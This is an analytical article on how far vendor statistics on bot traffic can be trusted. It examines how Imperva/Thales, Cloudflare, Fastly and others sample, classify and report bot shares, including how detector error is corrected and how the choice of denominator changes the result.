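# How reliable are vendor statistics on bot traffic and synthetic content?

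## What these figures count and how they can go wrong

Vendor statistics on bot traffic and synthetic content are companies' estimates of how much online activity comes from software and how much online material comes from AI. A bot is a program that sends requests to websites or apps without a person directing each one. A request is a message asking a server for something, such as a page or a picture. Synthetic content is text, sound, images or video that an AI system produced. Companies do most of the counting because most of this traffic and content passes through private networks. Security firms count bots on the sites they protect, call-screening firms count cloned voices on phone lines, marketing agencies run AI detectors over web pages, and streaming platforms count machine-made uploads. Journalists, officials and forecasters then quote the results, often as facts about the whole internet.

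Three 2026 figures for bots' share of web traffic differ, but all three may be right because they measure different kinds of traffic. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), published yearly by its security subsidiary Imperva, puts bots at 53% of the traffic that Imperva observes. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, had bots at 57.5% in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments*. That figure covers only HTML requests, which are requests for the page document itself, without the images, scripts, video and app data that come with it. On the same dashboard in the same month, bots made only about 35% of requests of every kind, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

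Most of the publishers are vendors, companies that sell products related to the problem their statistics describe. The download page for Thales' *2026 Bad Bot Report* (2026) advertises Imperva Advanced Bot Protection. Cloudflare announces in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that most traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated, and offers those customers tools to charge for access. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told investors on an earnings call that Cloudflare was preparing to charge AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) fractions of a penny per request, according to The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet. Cloudflare's ready to cash in*.

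### From raw data to headline

The publisher of a statistic starts with a population it wants to describe, such as all web traffic. It takes a sample, chooses a unit to count, runs a detector on the units, divides the number detected by some total and announces the result in a press release. Each of these steps can go wrong even if the publisher is honest.

Hardly any publisher of these statistics measures the whole population it writes about. Imperva measures traffic on sites that use Imperva, and a company with a bot problem has more reason to buy bot protection than a company without one. This creates selection bias, meaning that the sample differs systematically from the population the figure is supposed to describe.

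Research on DDoS attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working, offers good evidence of how much the sample matters. Companies that sell protection against these attacks publish regular reports on them, much as bot firms do. In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) reviewed 24 such reports and compared ten sets of academic and industry attack data from 2019 to 2023. Four academic sensors together recorded 28.5 million targets (counting an address once for each day an attack on it began), but only 0.55% of these appeared on all four. The companies' data also disagreed, with attacks aimed straight at the victim rising over the period at Netscout and falling slightly at Akamai. Akamai's service takes only customers who own a block of internet addresses that it can reroute, and Hiesgen and colleagues think this affects which attacks it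 sees.

The choice of unit can distort a figure just as much. Suppose one person opens a news page, which loads 40 pictures and scripts, while a crawler (a bot that collects pages) fetches only the text of three pages. The person has made 41 requests and the crawler 3, so the bot share is about 7% of all requests but 75% of HTML requests. This effect is very probably why Cloudflare's two figures can differ by more than 20 percentage points. Crime statistics have a similar problem. A breach at one company can expose the data of millions of people, and the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) questions whether it is fair to count the company as the only victim.

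Detection software then labels each item as bot or human, or as AI-made or human-made. Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Under Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, the company's public statistics count scores of 1 to 29 as bot and 30 or above as human. Moving the cutoff to 20 or 40 would change the bot share even if the traffic stayed the same. Scores can also change because Cloudflare retrains the model that produces them. On 24 September 2026 the bot share on its dashboard jumped about two points, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker interprets this as a change in classification.

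Counts depend on detection effort as well as thresholds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, reports that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a rising count may reflect a bigger detection team. Some categories are also inherently hard to detect. A bad bot is one that a security firm considers harmful or unwanted, and each firm sets its own definition. Imperva's definition, which ITPro quoted in *Bad bots are on the rise*, requires malicious intent, but Thales acknowledges in its 2026 report that surface signals alone no longer reveal intent.

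The denominator, the total that a percentage is a share of, is the part of a statistic most easily lost in reporting. The German news site heise online, in *Bots übernehmen Internet früher als gedacht*, reported both of Cloudflare's figures, with bots making about 57% of HTML requests and humans making 66% of all requests. Few outlets reported both. Hello Partner's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) did specify HTML content, but Tom's Hardware described the split as a share of "HTTP requests", which covers every kind of request, and TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) called it a share of "all traffic".

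Vendors contributed to the journalists' error by describing the traffic they observe as internet traffic. Prince's post announced that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time in the history of the internet. His colleagues Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of "traffic on the Internet" is now non-human. In a single Thales document, "all observed web traffic" in the body becomes "internet traffic" in the key findings. Thales's press release (2026) covers its method in two sentences, which name the teams that supplied the data but don't specify the sample, unit or detector. Hiesgen and colleagues found that DDoS vendors also leave out details of their methods. Even the most detailed of the 24 reports they studied did not clearly explain how the company identified an attack. They also suspect that marketing departments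 sometimes revise what the technical staff wrote.

### Pairs that headlines run together

A figure can survive all of this and still mislead, because readers take it for a different kind of quantity.

Level is how much of something there is, and growth is how fast the amount changes. Prevalence, the share of a defined population that has some property at a given time, is a level. A street with one burglary last year and five this year has seen a 400% rise and is still a fairly quiet street. Hiesgen and colleagues give the DDoS equivalent, a 500% increase that may be a small absolute change. The 2026 report from Thales has a striking case. Blocked requests from AI-driven bots rose from 2 million a day to 25 million, which is 12.5 times as many. The same report has Thales blocking 17.2 trillion bot requests over the year, or roughly 47 billion a day. The AI-driven ones therefore come to about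 0.05% of the total. A footnote adds that Thales widened its coverage of AI bots during 2025, so some unknown part of the rise is better detection. (Thales also believes that a much larger amount of AI-driven automation goes unverified, which would put the true level higher.)

Stock is everything that exists now, and flow is everything added in a given period. If a library with 100,000 books buys 2,000 a year and half of this year's purchases are comics, those comics are 50% of the flow and about 1% of the stock. Someone who reads "half of new books are comics" and concludes that half the library's books are comics has confused flow with stock, and the same mistake is easy to make with "half of new web pages".

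Volume is how much of a thing exists, while exposure is how much of it people see, hear or act on. Most of a household's mail may be advertising, but the household may still spend nearly all its reading time on the rest. Bot traffic can be high without any exposure, because no person is involved when a crawler fetches a page. Someone visiting a site where bots make most of the requests may never come across a bot.

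Attempts are different from losses. Someone who tries 100 car doors, finds one unlocked and takes £20 has made 100 attempts and caused one loss of £20. The 17.2 trillion requests that Thales blocked are, by definition, failed attempts. The National Academies panel treats deflected attempts as a separate measure that might inform crime figures but is not itself a crime figure. It also separates cybersecurity incidents from crimes, since a technical fault or a simple mistake can cause an incident.

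### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Of all these problems, detector error is the one with a formula. A detector can go wrong in two ways. Its false positive rate is the share of truly human items that it labels as bot or AI. Its false negative rate is the share of true bot or AI items that it labels as human. Call these rates $a$ and $b$, the true share $p$ and the observed share $q$. The observed share consists of the real cases that the detector catches plus the human items that it flags by mistake:

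$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The true share is the observed share minus the false positive rate, all divided by one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

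The table applies it to four observed shares for two detectors. Both have a 2% false positive rate, but one misses 2% of real cases and the other misses 20%.

| Observed share | True share if both error rates are 2% | True share if false positives are 2% and false negatives 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | below zero, so impossible | below zero, so impossible |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
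| 50% | 50% | 61.5% |

The 2% row matters most. The detector will flag about 20 of every 1,000 articles that people wrote, so anyone who reports the raw count will announce that 2% of articles come from AI when none do. At an observed 10%, the headline figure is only a little too high, but about 18 of every 100 flagged items are human. At 50% the errors cancel, because in every 1,000 items the detector misses 10 bots and mislabels 10 people. They cancel there only if the two error rates are equal, as the last column shows.

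When something is rare, like a cloned voice on a bank's phone line, false positives can make up most of the count, so even a detector that does very well in tests may give the bank no useful estimate of how common the fraud is. When something makes up half the total, a small false positive rate hardly matters, and the main concern is how much the detector misses. Correcting for false positives and misses addresses only detector error. Even a perfectly accurate detector gives the wrong answer for the internet if the sample is unrepresentative.

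A result below zero means that the error rates cannot be right for the data at hand. This can easily happen because, as Edwards and colleagues note, analysts rarely know the rates with certainty. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 true cases and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Without that one false positive, the corrected figure would have been about 5.7%.

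The detector's measured rates must also hold for the material being studied, which may differ from the material it was tested on. An AI detector that performs well on student essays may do badly on product descriptions or on the output of a newer model. Hiesgen and colleagues saw no way to estimate accuracy with confidence for DDoS attacks, because no definitive list of real attacks exists to test against. Bot traffic has much the same problem, because there is no definitive record of which requests came from people.

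### Why people use vendor data anyway

Vendors can observe activity that outside researchers can't. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss and colleagues, and a firm that screens calls for banks hears calls that no researcher could lawfully record. In the DDoS study, Netscout, which receives attack statistics from more than 500 internet providers and 1,500 other businesses, compared a sample of the attack targets it had recorded with the academic records. The four academic sensors together had seen 23% of the targets in that sample. But the sample matched only 2% to 6% of the targets that each academic sensor had recorded, partly because Netscout left out its less severe alerts.

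Vendors sometimes publish figures that don't suit their commercial interests. The security company F5 reported a 9.7% fall in DDoS attacks for 2022. Netscout, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, reported a 17% fall in one major type, attacks that bounce traffic off third-party servers. It credited the fall to an industry campaign, so the news was not entirely bad for its business. The data sets that Hiesgen and colleagues assembled, which include data from independent sensors, also showed a drop between 2021 and 2022, though its size varied.

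Criticism of vendor data is mostly about which figures vendors select and emphasize. Hiesgen and colleagues accuse some vendors of cherry-picking numbers to convince readers that attacks are growing, and observe that the message tends to get vaguer when the data point to a decline. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar complaint in its review of research on whether services that gather information about attackers pay for themselves, much of which is sponsored by vendors. It concludes that the funding bias "does not necessarily invalidate the data" but calls for careful scrutiny. That seems right, since a commercial interest is a reason to check a figure but not evidence that the figure is false. Throwing out vendor data would often leave nothing to check. The National Academies panel doubts that any single source can cover cybercrime and wants a clearinghouse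 to weigh public and private data together.

Researchers can sometimes check a vendor's data without full access to it. Hiesgen and colleagues sent Netscout and Akamai a list of targets seen by academic sensors, and each company returned only the targets that also appeared in its own records. The customers stayed anonymous, and both sides learned how much they had been missing.

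## Imperva's claim that bots make up most web traffic

Imperva's yearly report is the best-known source for the claim that bots make up most web traffic. In the 2026 edition, which covers 2025, Thales (2026) puts automated traffic at 53% and human traffic at 47%. Bad bots account for 40% of all traffic, and "good bots", the company's term for harmless automation such as search-engine crawlers, account for 13%. The previous edition, Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025), put bots at 51% for 2024, with 37% bad and 14% good. The number of bot requests that Imperva blocked in a year rose from 13 trillion in the earlier edition to 17.2 trillion in the later one.

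So the whole increase came from bad bots, which is the category that depends most on Imperva's own judgment.

### What Imperva discloses

Neither edition has a methodology section. The 2025 edition ends with a page explaining that the data come from Imperva's global network and include the 13 trillion blocked requests, spread over thousands of domains. The 2026 edition has no such explanation. The sample is evidently Imperva's customers, but Imperva doesn't disclose how many sites it used, how it chose them or how it weighted them. It counts blocked bots in requests but doesn't specify whether the 53% is a share of requests or of visits, and one visit can involve dozens of requests.

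Thales doesn't define "attack" in the 2026 edition, which makes its figures hard to reconcile. It writes that simple bot attacks grew by more than 230% in 2025, while their share of all bot attacks fell from 44% to 42%. Both can be true only if total bot attacks more than tripled, but blocked bot requests rose by about a third. Either one of these figures is wrong or an "attack" is something other than a blocked request.

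The definitions are a little better. In the 2025 edition, Imperva also counts programs that copy a site's data without permission as malicious. It classes tools that monitor whether a website is working as good bots, so they count toward the 51%. Thales says its software tells the types apart by testing the visitor's browser, watching behavior, applying machine learning and checking the connection against intelligence about known threats, using over 700 signals in all. Thales promises "unparalleled precision and accuracy" but publishes no false positive or false negative rate, so nobody outside the company can correct the 53% for detector error.

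Calls to APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate directly with a server, are less clear-cut. The count includes bots that attack APIs, since Thales reports that 27% of bot attacks hit them. But a phone app also calls an API when someone opens it, and neither edition explains whether such calls count as human traffic, count as good bots or are excluded from the total.

Counting automated fetches for human readers as bot traffic can give bots the majority. Incapsula, a website-security service that is now part of Imperva, published a series of bot counts in the 2010s that ended with Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016*. The most active bot that year, with 4.4% of all traffic, fetched pages for people to read inside Facebook's mobile app. Fetchers of this general kind made up 12.2% of traffic, and over 69% of their activity, or about 8% of all traffic, came from mobile apps and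 services. Bots made up 51.8% of traffic in total, so people would have had a clear majority if Incapsula had counted those fetches as human.

### Why Imperva's customers aren't typical

Airlines have fares worth scraping and banks have accounts worth breaking into, so they attract bots that a village choir's website doesn't. Some companies also buy protection because they already have a bot problem. Thales describes a bank that saw a surge of automated logins before it had set up bot protection, and then brought in Imperva's analysts. Imperva's 2025 edition describes a talent agency where bad bots made up 83% of the traffic. Protection may even add to the bot count, because a blocked bot can try again thousands of times, while a blocked person usually gives up.

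Distil Networks, which started the *Bad Bot Report*, warned in *The 2015 Bad Bot Landscape Report* (2015) that its customers cared more than most about stopping bots and so might be more heavily targeted than an average website. It also left out its largest customer, because that one company would have distorted the results. Yirka (2013), in *Incapsula reports that web bots now account for 61% of web traffic*, raised the same doubt about Incapsula's clients. The two latest editions of the *Bad Bot Report* carry no such warning.

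The true share isn't necessarily lower, though. Crawlers and attack bots visit small sites whether or not any people do. In Incapsula's 2016 sample, bots made 93.3% of visits to sites with ten or fewer human visitors a day. In the 2015 sample, they made 85.4% of visits to the least popular sites and 39.7% of visits to sites with over 100,000 visits a day, according to MarketingProfs' *How Much Traffic to Websites Comes From Bots?*. Most websites are small, so the bot share on a typical site could well be higher than anything Imperva reports, even if the bot share of all visits, which big sites dominate, is lower.

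The overall bot share therefore depends heavily on the mix of customers. In the 2026 edition, bots make up about 26% of traffic to gambling sites and 84% of traffic to entertainment and arts sites. These are extreme cases, but if 4% of the network's traffic moved from gambling sites to entertainment and arts sites, the overall bot share would rise by 2.3 points, compared with the actual rise of two points from 2024 to 2025.

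### Two series under one name

Imperva has inherited two series of bot traffic reports, one from Incapsula and one from Distil, which it bought in 2019. Its numbering continues Distil's, since Distil Networks (2016) called that year's edition its third and Imperva calls the 2025 edition its twelfth. Imperva's ten-year chart also starts with Distil's figures for 2015, which Dark Reading's *Majority of Bad Bots Behave Like Humans* (2016) reported as 54% human traffic and 27% good bots. Incapsula's figures for that year were 51.5% and 19.5%.

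| Year | Incapsula: all bots | Distil, later Imperva: all bots | Distil, later Imperva: bad bots only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 51% | no report | no report |
| 2013 | 61.5% | 45.2% | 24.2% |
| 2014 | 56% | 59.1% | 22.8% |
| 2015 | 48.5% | 46% | 18.6% |
| 2016 | 51.8% | 39% | 20% |
| 2017 | ended | 42% | 22% |
| 2018 | | 38% | 20% |
| 2019 | | 37% | 24% |
| 2020 | | 41% | 26% |
| 2021 | | 42% | 28% |
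| 2022 | | 47% | 30% |
| 2023 | | 49.6% | 32% |
| 2024 | | 51% | 37% |
| 2025 | | 53% | 40% |

The early reports did find bot majorities. Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) is the source of the 61% figure, and Incapsula found more bot than human traffic in four of its five reports. But the two series differ by 16 points for 2013 and about 13 for 2016, and between 2013 and 2014 one fell by more than five points while the other rose by 14, even though both firms were looking at the same web and selling similar services. The step from 49.6% to 51% is very small compared with these differences.

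Some of the movement within each series is also suspect. Incapsula waited for new classification features before it collected the 2013 data, so better detection may explain part of that year's jump from 51%. Imperva's *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015) sampled 35,000 sites, each with at least ten human visitors a day. For 2016, Imperva chose 100,000 sites at random and mentioned no minimum. Average visits per site over 90 days fell from about 543,000 to 167,000, and smaller sites get proportionally more bots. Imperva called the return to a bot majority a correction and attributed it to increased activity by good bots, mentioning the different samples only in passing.

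### "For the first time in a decade"

Imperva announced in its 2025 report that automated traffic had passed human activity "for the first time in a decade". This is correct for the Distil series, in which bots made up 59.1% of traffic in 2014 and did not have a majority again until 2024. But in the Incapsula series, which Imperva published under its own name, bots last had a majority in 2016, only eight years before 2024.

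The previous year's claim fits neither series. Thales' *Bots now make up nearly half of all internet traffic globally* (2024) called 49.6% the highest level since Imperva began monitoring automated traffic in 2013, but Incapsula measured 61.5% in 2013 and Distil measured 59.1% in 2014.

Thales also sees "a consistent increase" in bot traffic over the past ten years. But in its own chart the bot share fell from 46% in 2015 to 37% in 2019 and only then began to climb. Imperva's 2025 edition attributes the growth in bad bots in 2019 largely to the COVID-19 pandemic, which barely touched that year. (The chart also labels the 2015 bad-bot segment 15%, which makes the bar add up to 96%. Both editions have the error.)

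A bigger problem with reading the series as a trend is that the two latest editions give different figures for the same year. The 2025 edition reports that 46% of bad bots in 2024 disguised themselves as Chrome and 17% as Mobile Safari. The 2026 edition puts those shares at 39% and 7%. Thales doesn't explain the revision. The sample or the classification must have changed, though the headline figure for bad bots stayed at 37%.

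The amount of traffic in the sample also seems to have changed a lot. ITPro reported nearly 6 trillion blocked bad-bot requests for 2023 and 13 trillion for 2024. If Imperva blocks every bad bot and nothing else, and its percentages are shares of requests, then dividing the blocked requests by the bad-bot share gives the network's total traffic, about 19 trillion requests in 2023, 35 trillion in 2024 and 43 trillion in 2025. Human requests would have grown from roughly 9 trillion to 17 trillion to 20 trillion. These assumptions are crude, but unless they are badly off, the sample nearly doubled in 2024, the year bots passed 50%, probably because Imperva gained customers or started measuring more of their traffic. In its web summary *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), Imperva writes that "human activity" has declined to 47% and keeps falling, but that figure is the human share of traffic, and the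 number of human requests on Imperva's network very likely grew.

### What counts as an AI-driven attack

*AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Dominate Internet Traffic in 2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, reports the 12.5-fold rise in AI-driven attacks, from 2 million a day to 25 million. Knowing what Imperva included in the 2024 baseline helps in judging this increase.

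Imperva's 2025 edition sorts those attacks by "AI tool". It attributes 54% to ByteSpider, the crawler of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, 26% to Apple's AppleBot, 13% to Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 6% to ChatGPT's page fetcher. These are ordinary crawlers and fetchers, and any simple script can use their names. Imperva itself thinks ByteSpider comes first because criminals disguise their bots as well-known crawlers. If so, the name is no evidence of AI. If the requests really came from ByteDance, the company was collecting web pages, and whether that is an attack depends on whether the site's owner objected.

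Many of these attacks may be nothing more than visits from bots that the site's owner didn't want. About 48% of the attacks in the baseline fall under "custom rules". Imperva presents these as a type of threat, but in the 2026 edition Thales describes customer-defined rules as a sign that many administrators don't want AI bots on their sites. A newspaper that blocks ClaudeBot to keep its articles out of training data would apparently add to the number of AI-powered cyberattacks. Imperva's definition of a bad bot does cover taking data without permission, so the label has some basis, but most readers will picture something else.

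The 2026 edition makes the distinction between good and bad bots even less clear. Thales lists AI crawlers among the benign automation that makes up the 13%, but the same crawler can count as an AI-driven attack on a site where a customer's rule blocks it. Crawlers that gather data for AI models make up 85% of the AI traffic that Thales can detect. Thales's bad-bot rules caught 8.8% of these crawlers' sessions, and customers' own rules caught 11.9%.

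Growth in attacks and changes in labelling probably both contributed to the increase. AI companies may have sent more crawlers, more customers may have chosen to block them, and Thales widened its coverage of AI bots in 2025. Meta's main crawler is absent from the 2025 edition's list of AI tools but makes up 44% of AI crawler traffic in a one-week sample in the 2026 edition. Thales could separate real growth from wider coverage by recounting 2025 with the 2024 list of bots. Until it does, the 12.5 figure measures the increase in AI-labelled requests that Imperva blocked, and it would be unwise to read it as the growth rate of criminal activity.

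### How much the series is worth

Imperva has a good case for the series as a record of change. One firm has published the whole series, which goes back through Distil to 2013 and draws on a very large network. A constant bias in the choice of customers cancels out in comparisons between years. The publishers have also sometimes reported improvement. Incapsula titled its 2015 report "Humans Take Back the Web", and Distil's press release for the same year announced an overall decrease in bad bot activity.

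The bad-bot share rose every year from 20% in 2018 to 40% in 2025, an increase that is hard to explain by changes in customer mix alone. In 2025 the share ranged from 24% on law and government sites to 62% on telecom sites. At those rates, a 20-point rise would require more than half of the network's traffic to move from the least affected industry to the most affected one. Better detection could explain more of the rise, but no published figure shows how much. Still, the bad-bot share has probably grown considerably on the sites Imperva protects. The year in which all bots passed 50% of traffic there is much less certain, because a new client list or a retuned detector could easily shift the share by two points.

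Even with trillions of requests, Imperva's series can't show what share of all web traffic comes from bots, because a larger sample of the same kind of customer has the same bias. Fastly, whose network also delivers and protects other companies' websites, found that bots made up 29% of traffic in the third quarter of 2025, according to Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says*. Thales reports 53% for that year.

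## Cloudflare's count, and why other networks report different shares

Cloudflare's sample is less lopsided than Imperva's. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that the company handled an average of over 81 million requests a second in 2025, for millions of websites and apps. Its customers include small sites on a free plan as well as companies that buy bot protection. Outsiders can compare Cloudflare's claims with the data on its public dashboard, Cloudflare Radar, and its best-known claim doesn't hold up well in that comparison.

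Prince announced on X on 3 June 2026 that bots had passed human traffic online. He had first expected this at the end of 2027, then in early 2027, and he attributed the early arrival to "agentic traffic", meaning requests from AI agents. The dashboard's figure changes from day to day, so published figures differ. Tom's Hardware reported 57.5%, TechSpot reported about 56%, with a high of 62% in the preceding week, and IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) reported 57.6%.

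All of these are shares of HTML requests. For all requests, TechnologyChecker's quarterly averages of Radar's data were 30.1% for the third quarter of 2025 and 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026. The June 2026 average was 34.8%.

### How the same traffic gives 57% and 35%

Suppose 100 people each load one page, and each page takes 50 requests, one for the HTML document and 49 for pictures, scripts and other files. Meanwhile, bots send 2,700 requests, of which 135 are for HTML documents.

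| | Requests of every kind | HTML requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5,000 | 100 |
| Bots | 2,700 | 135 |
| Bots' share | 35% | 57% |

These invented numbers reproduce both of Cloudflare's real ones, and the bots don't have to behave very strangely. HTML makes up 2% of the people's requests and 5% of the bots' requests. If $h$ is the fraction of human requests that are for HTML and $b$ is the same fraction for bots, then

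$$\frac{\text{bot HTML requests}}{\text{human HTML requests}} = \frac{\text{all bot requests}}{\text{all human requests}} \times \frac{b}{h}$$

Cloudflare's June shares give 1.35 on the left and 0.53 for the first ratio on the right, so $b/h$ was about 2.5 on its network too. A bot's request only had to be about two and a half times as likely as a person's to be for a page. Even so, 19 of every 20 bot requests in the example are for something other than a page. Some crawlers read only text, but other bots download pictures, call APIs or try stolen passwords.

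Which share is better depends on the question. A publisher who sells advertising next to articles cares who is loading the pages, and the HTML share comes closer to measuring that. Someone who pays for servers cares more about requests of every kind. The HTML share also leaves out much of what people do in phone apps, which often fetch data without loading a web page, so an hour of scrolling through an app may add nothing to the human count.

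Cloudflare doesn't always say which share it is reporting. When it announced on 30 September 2026 that most traffic to its customers' sites was automated, the announcement's summary didn't mention HTML. Bots made just under 40% of all requests that week, according to Radar.

### Bots were already ahead on HTML pages

Cloudflare's own review of 2025 contradicts Prince's claim that bots had never passed humans before. Belson divided HTML requests among people, AI bots, Google's main crawler (which collects pages for both search and AI training) and all other bots, which the review labels "non-AI". At the start of 2025, non-AI bots made half of HTML requests and people made 43%, so bots of all kinds made about 57%.

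In the first days of June 2025, non-AI bots' share of HTML requests exceeded people's by as much as 25 points. Belson doesn't give the two shares for those days, but they can't add up to more than 100%, so when the gap was 25 points, people made at most 37.5% of requests and bots at least 62.5%. The gap then narrowed, and on 2 December people made 47% of requests and non-AI bots 44%. Bots of all kinds still made 53%.

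The 57.5% Prince announced was therefore about the same as the share 17 months earlier, and at least five points below the previous June's peak. Across all requests, the monthly averages TechnologyChecker has published for 2026 never exceed 37%. Prince's claim of a "first time" doesn't fit either measure.

TechSpot reports that Prince dated the crossover to the preceding few months, which may be partly right. From 11 September 2025 onward, people sometimes made more HTML requests than non-AI bots, so they may have made the majority of all HTML requests on some days that winter. Even so, the crossover would have been a return to an earlier bot majority.

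Belson noted in December 2025 that Radar's bot share covered all content types. On 20 May 2026, two weeks before Prince's announcement, Cloudflare (2026) added a content filter to Radar's "Bot vs. Human" chart, and on Radar's *Traffic Worldwide* page the chart now opens with that filter set to HTML. The bot share shown on the chart rose from about 32% in April to about 57% in June, mostly because of the filter. Prince may well have worked from internal figures, but nobody could have told from the public chart that bots had made most HTML requests the year before.

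Bots' share of all requests rose from 29.6% in January 2026 to 34.8% in June, after barely moving through most of 2025. It's less clear that agents caused the rise. AI bots averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, according to Belson. TechnologyChecker found on Radar that 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 was in response to a user's question, while 47.6% was to collect training data.

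Claude-User, the program that fetches pages when someone asks Anthropic's chatbot a question, is better evidence for Prince's claim. Its share of requests from verified bots, whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed, rose from below 3.1% in May to 10.8% in June. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare began to recognize the program that month. If so, Cloudflare may have counted some of its requests as human before, and the June rise in the overall share, the largest monthly rise of the year, would be partly due to the relabelling. Agents that Cloudflare doesn't recognize lower the measured share instead. In Cloudflare's monitoring of logins and sign-ups, requests from unrecognized AI assistants "appear as ordinary traffic", according to its *Changelog*. Radar's data don't show how much of the growth came from agents.

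### How Cloudflare decides what is a bot

Cloudflare can't rely on bots to identify themselves. In June 2026, 78.6% of bot requests claimed to come from the Chrome browser, compared with 68.3% of human requests. Cloudflare instead scores each request and counts those scoring 1 to 29 as bot traffic.

According to Cloudflare's documentation, several programs contribute to the score. One compares every request with a database of known malicious fingerprints. A match normally gets a score of 1, but sometimes gets 29 while Cloudflare checks whether the fingerprint overlaps with other traffic. A machine-learning model sets most of the remaining scores. It uses the request's headers, the visitor's session and browser signals to estimate the probability that the visitor is human. A hidden script looks for headless browsers, which software operates without a visible window. Customers can also have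 an anomaly detector that flags requests unlike the site's usual traffic. A cookie links each visitor's requests, so one odd request is less likely to get a person classified as a bot.

Only enterprise customers get the full set, so scores on small sites may rest on less evidence. If Cloudflare redirects a request before the bot software runs, the request gets a placeholder score of 0, which apparently falls outside both the bot and human classes on Cloudflare Radar.

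Cloudflare gives no error rates in this documentation, but the correction formula lets us estimate how much errors would change the bot share. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of human requests, it would have to miss about 31% of bot requests for bots to make up half of all requests while Radar shows 35.5%. That miss rate is high but possible, since many bots imitate Chrome. If the detector still flagged 2% of human requests but missed only 10% of bot requests, the true share would be about 38%.

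The detector also changed during the period these comparisons cover. Cloudflare made version 9 of its machine-learning model the default on 8 May 2025. In the summer of 2026 it began rolling out Precursor, a script that tracks a visitor's behavior throughout a session and can adjust the bot score. On 31 August it launched a model that it retrains frequently, whereas earlier versions had stayed fixed for months or years. Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) presents the new model as a way to make automated attacks too expensive to sustain. These changes probably improved the scores, but they may also have raised the bot count.

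The jump on 24 September 2026 may be an example. Bots' share of all requests averaged 35.2% over the first 23 days of the month and 39.6% over the last seven, and the mix of devices that bots claimed to use didn't change. Cloudflare was introducing the new model around that time, but had posted no explanation for the jump by 1 October. That week raised the quarterly average by only about a third of a percentage point. If the new level lasts, it will raise the fourth-quarter average much more.

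The increase between January and June is harder to attribute to changes in the detector, because it came before both Precursor and the frequently retrained model. The bot share also didn't jump after Cloudflare introduced a model in May 2025, going from 30.4% in the second quarter of that year to 30.1% in the third. So most of the 5.4-point increase between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 probably reflects a real change in traffic, with some uncertainty about June.

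Breakdowns by type of bot are less stable. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare stopped using "verified bot" as a separate classification. It also relabelled past data on AI crawling. When TechnologyChecker pulled the August data again, it found that the relabelling had moved about eight percentage points of that month's total from search to training, although the crawlers' behaviour had not changed.

### What other networks report

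Fastly classes bots on its list of legitimate tools, such as search crawlers, as wanted and all others as unwanted. Fastly's *Threat Insights Report* (2025) puts unwanted bots at 25.3% of traffic and wanted bots at 3.6% for the third quarter of 2025, for a total of about 29%. Cloudflare's bot share of all requests for the same quarter was only about a point higher. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) puts bots at 49% of requests in January 2026.

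HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, publishes a yearly benchmark report. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarizes HUMAN's analysis of over one quadrillion "interactions" from 2025, which found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reports AI bots as a share of all bot traffic. Neither figure measures how much traffic is automated, although people often cite them alongside figures that do.

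| Network | Period | Unit | Denominator | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare, from TechnologyChecker | Q3 2025 | Requests of every kind | All requests to customers' sites | 30.1% bots |
| Cloudflare, from TechnologyChecker | Q3 2026 | Requests of every kind | All requests to customers' sites | 35.5% bots |
| Cloudflare, from Belson | 2 December 2025 | HTML requests | HTML requests to customers' sites | 53% bots |
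| Cloudflare, from Tom's Hardware | Early June 2026 | HTML requests | HTML requests to customers' sites | 57.5% bots |
| Fastly | Q3 2025 | Requests | Traffic in its security data | 29% bots |
| Fastly | January 2026 | Requests | Traffic through its firewall and bot products | 49% bots |
| HUMAN Security | 2025 | "Interactions" | Traffic of about 1,200 customers | AI-driven traffic nearly tripled |
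| Akamai | 2025 report | Bot traffic | All bot traffic on its platform | Nearly 1% AI bots |

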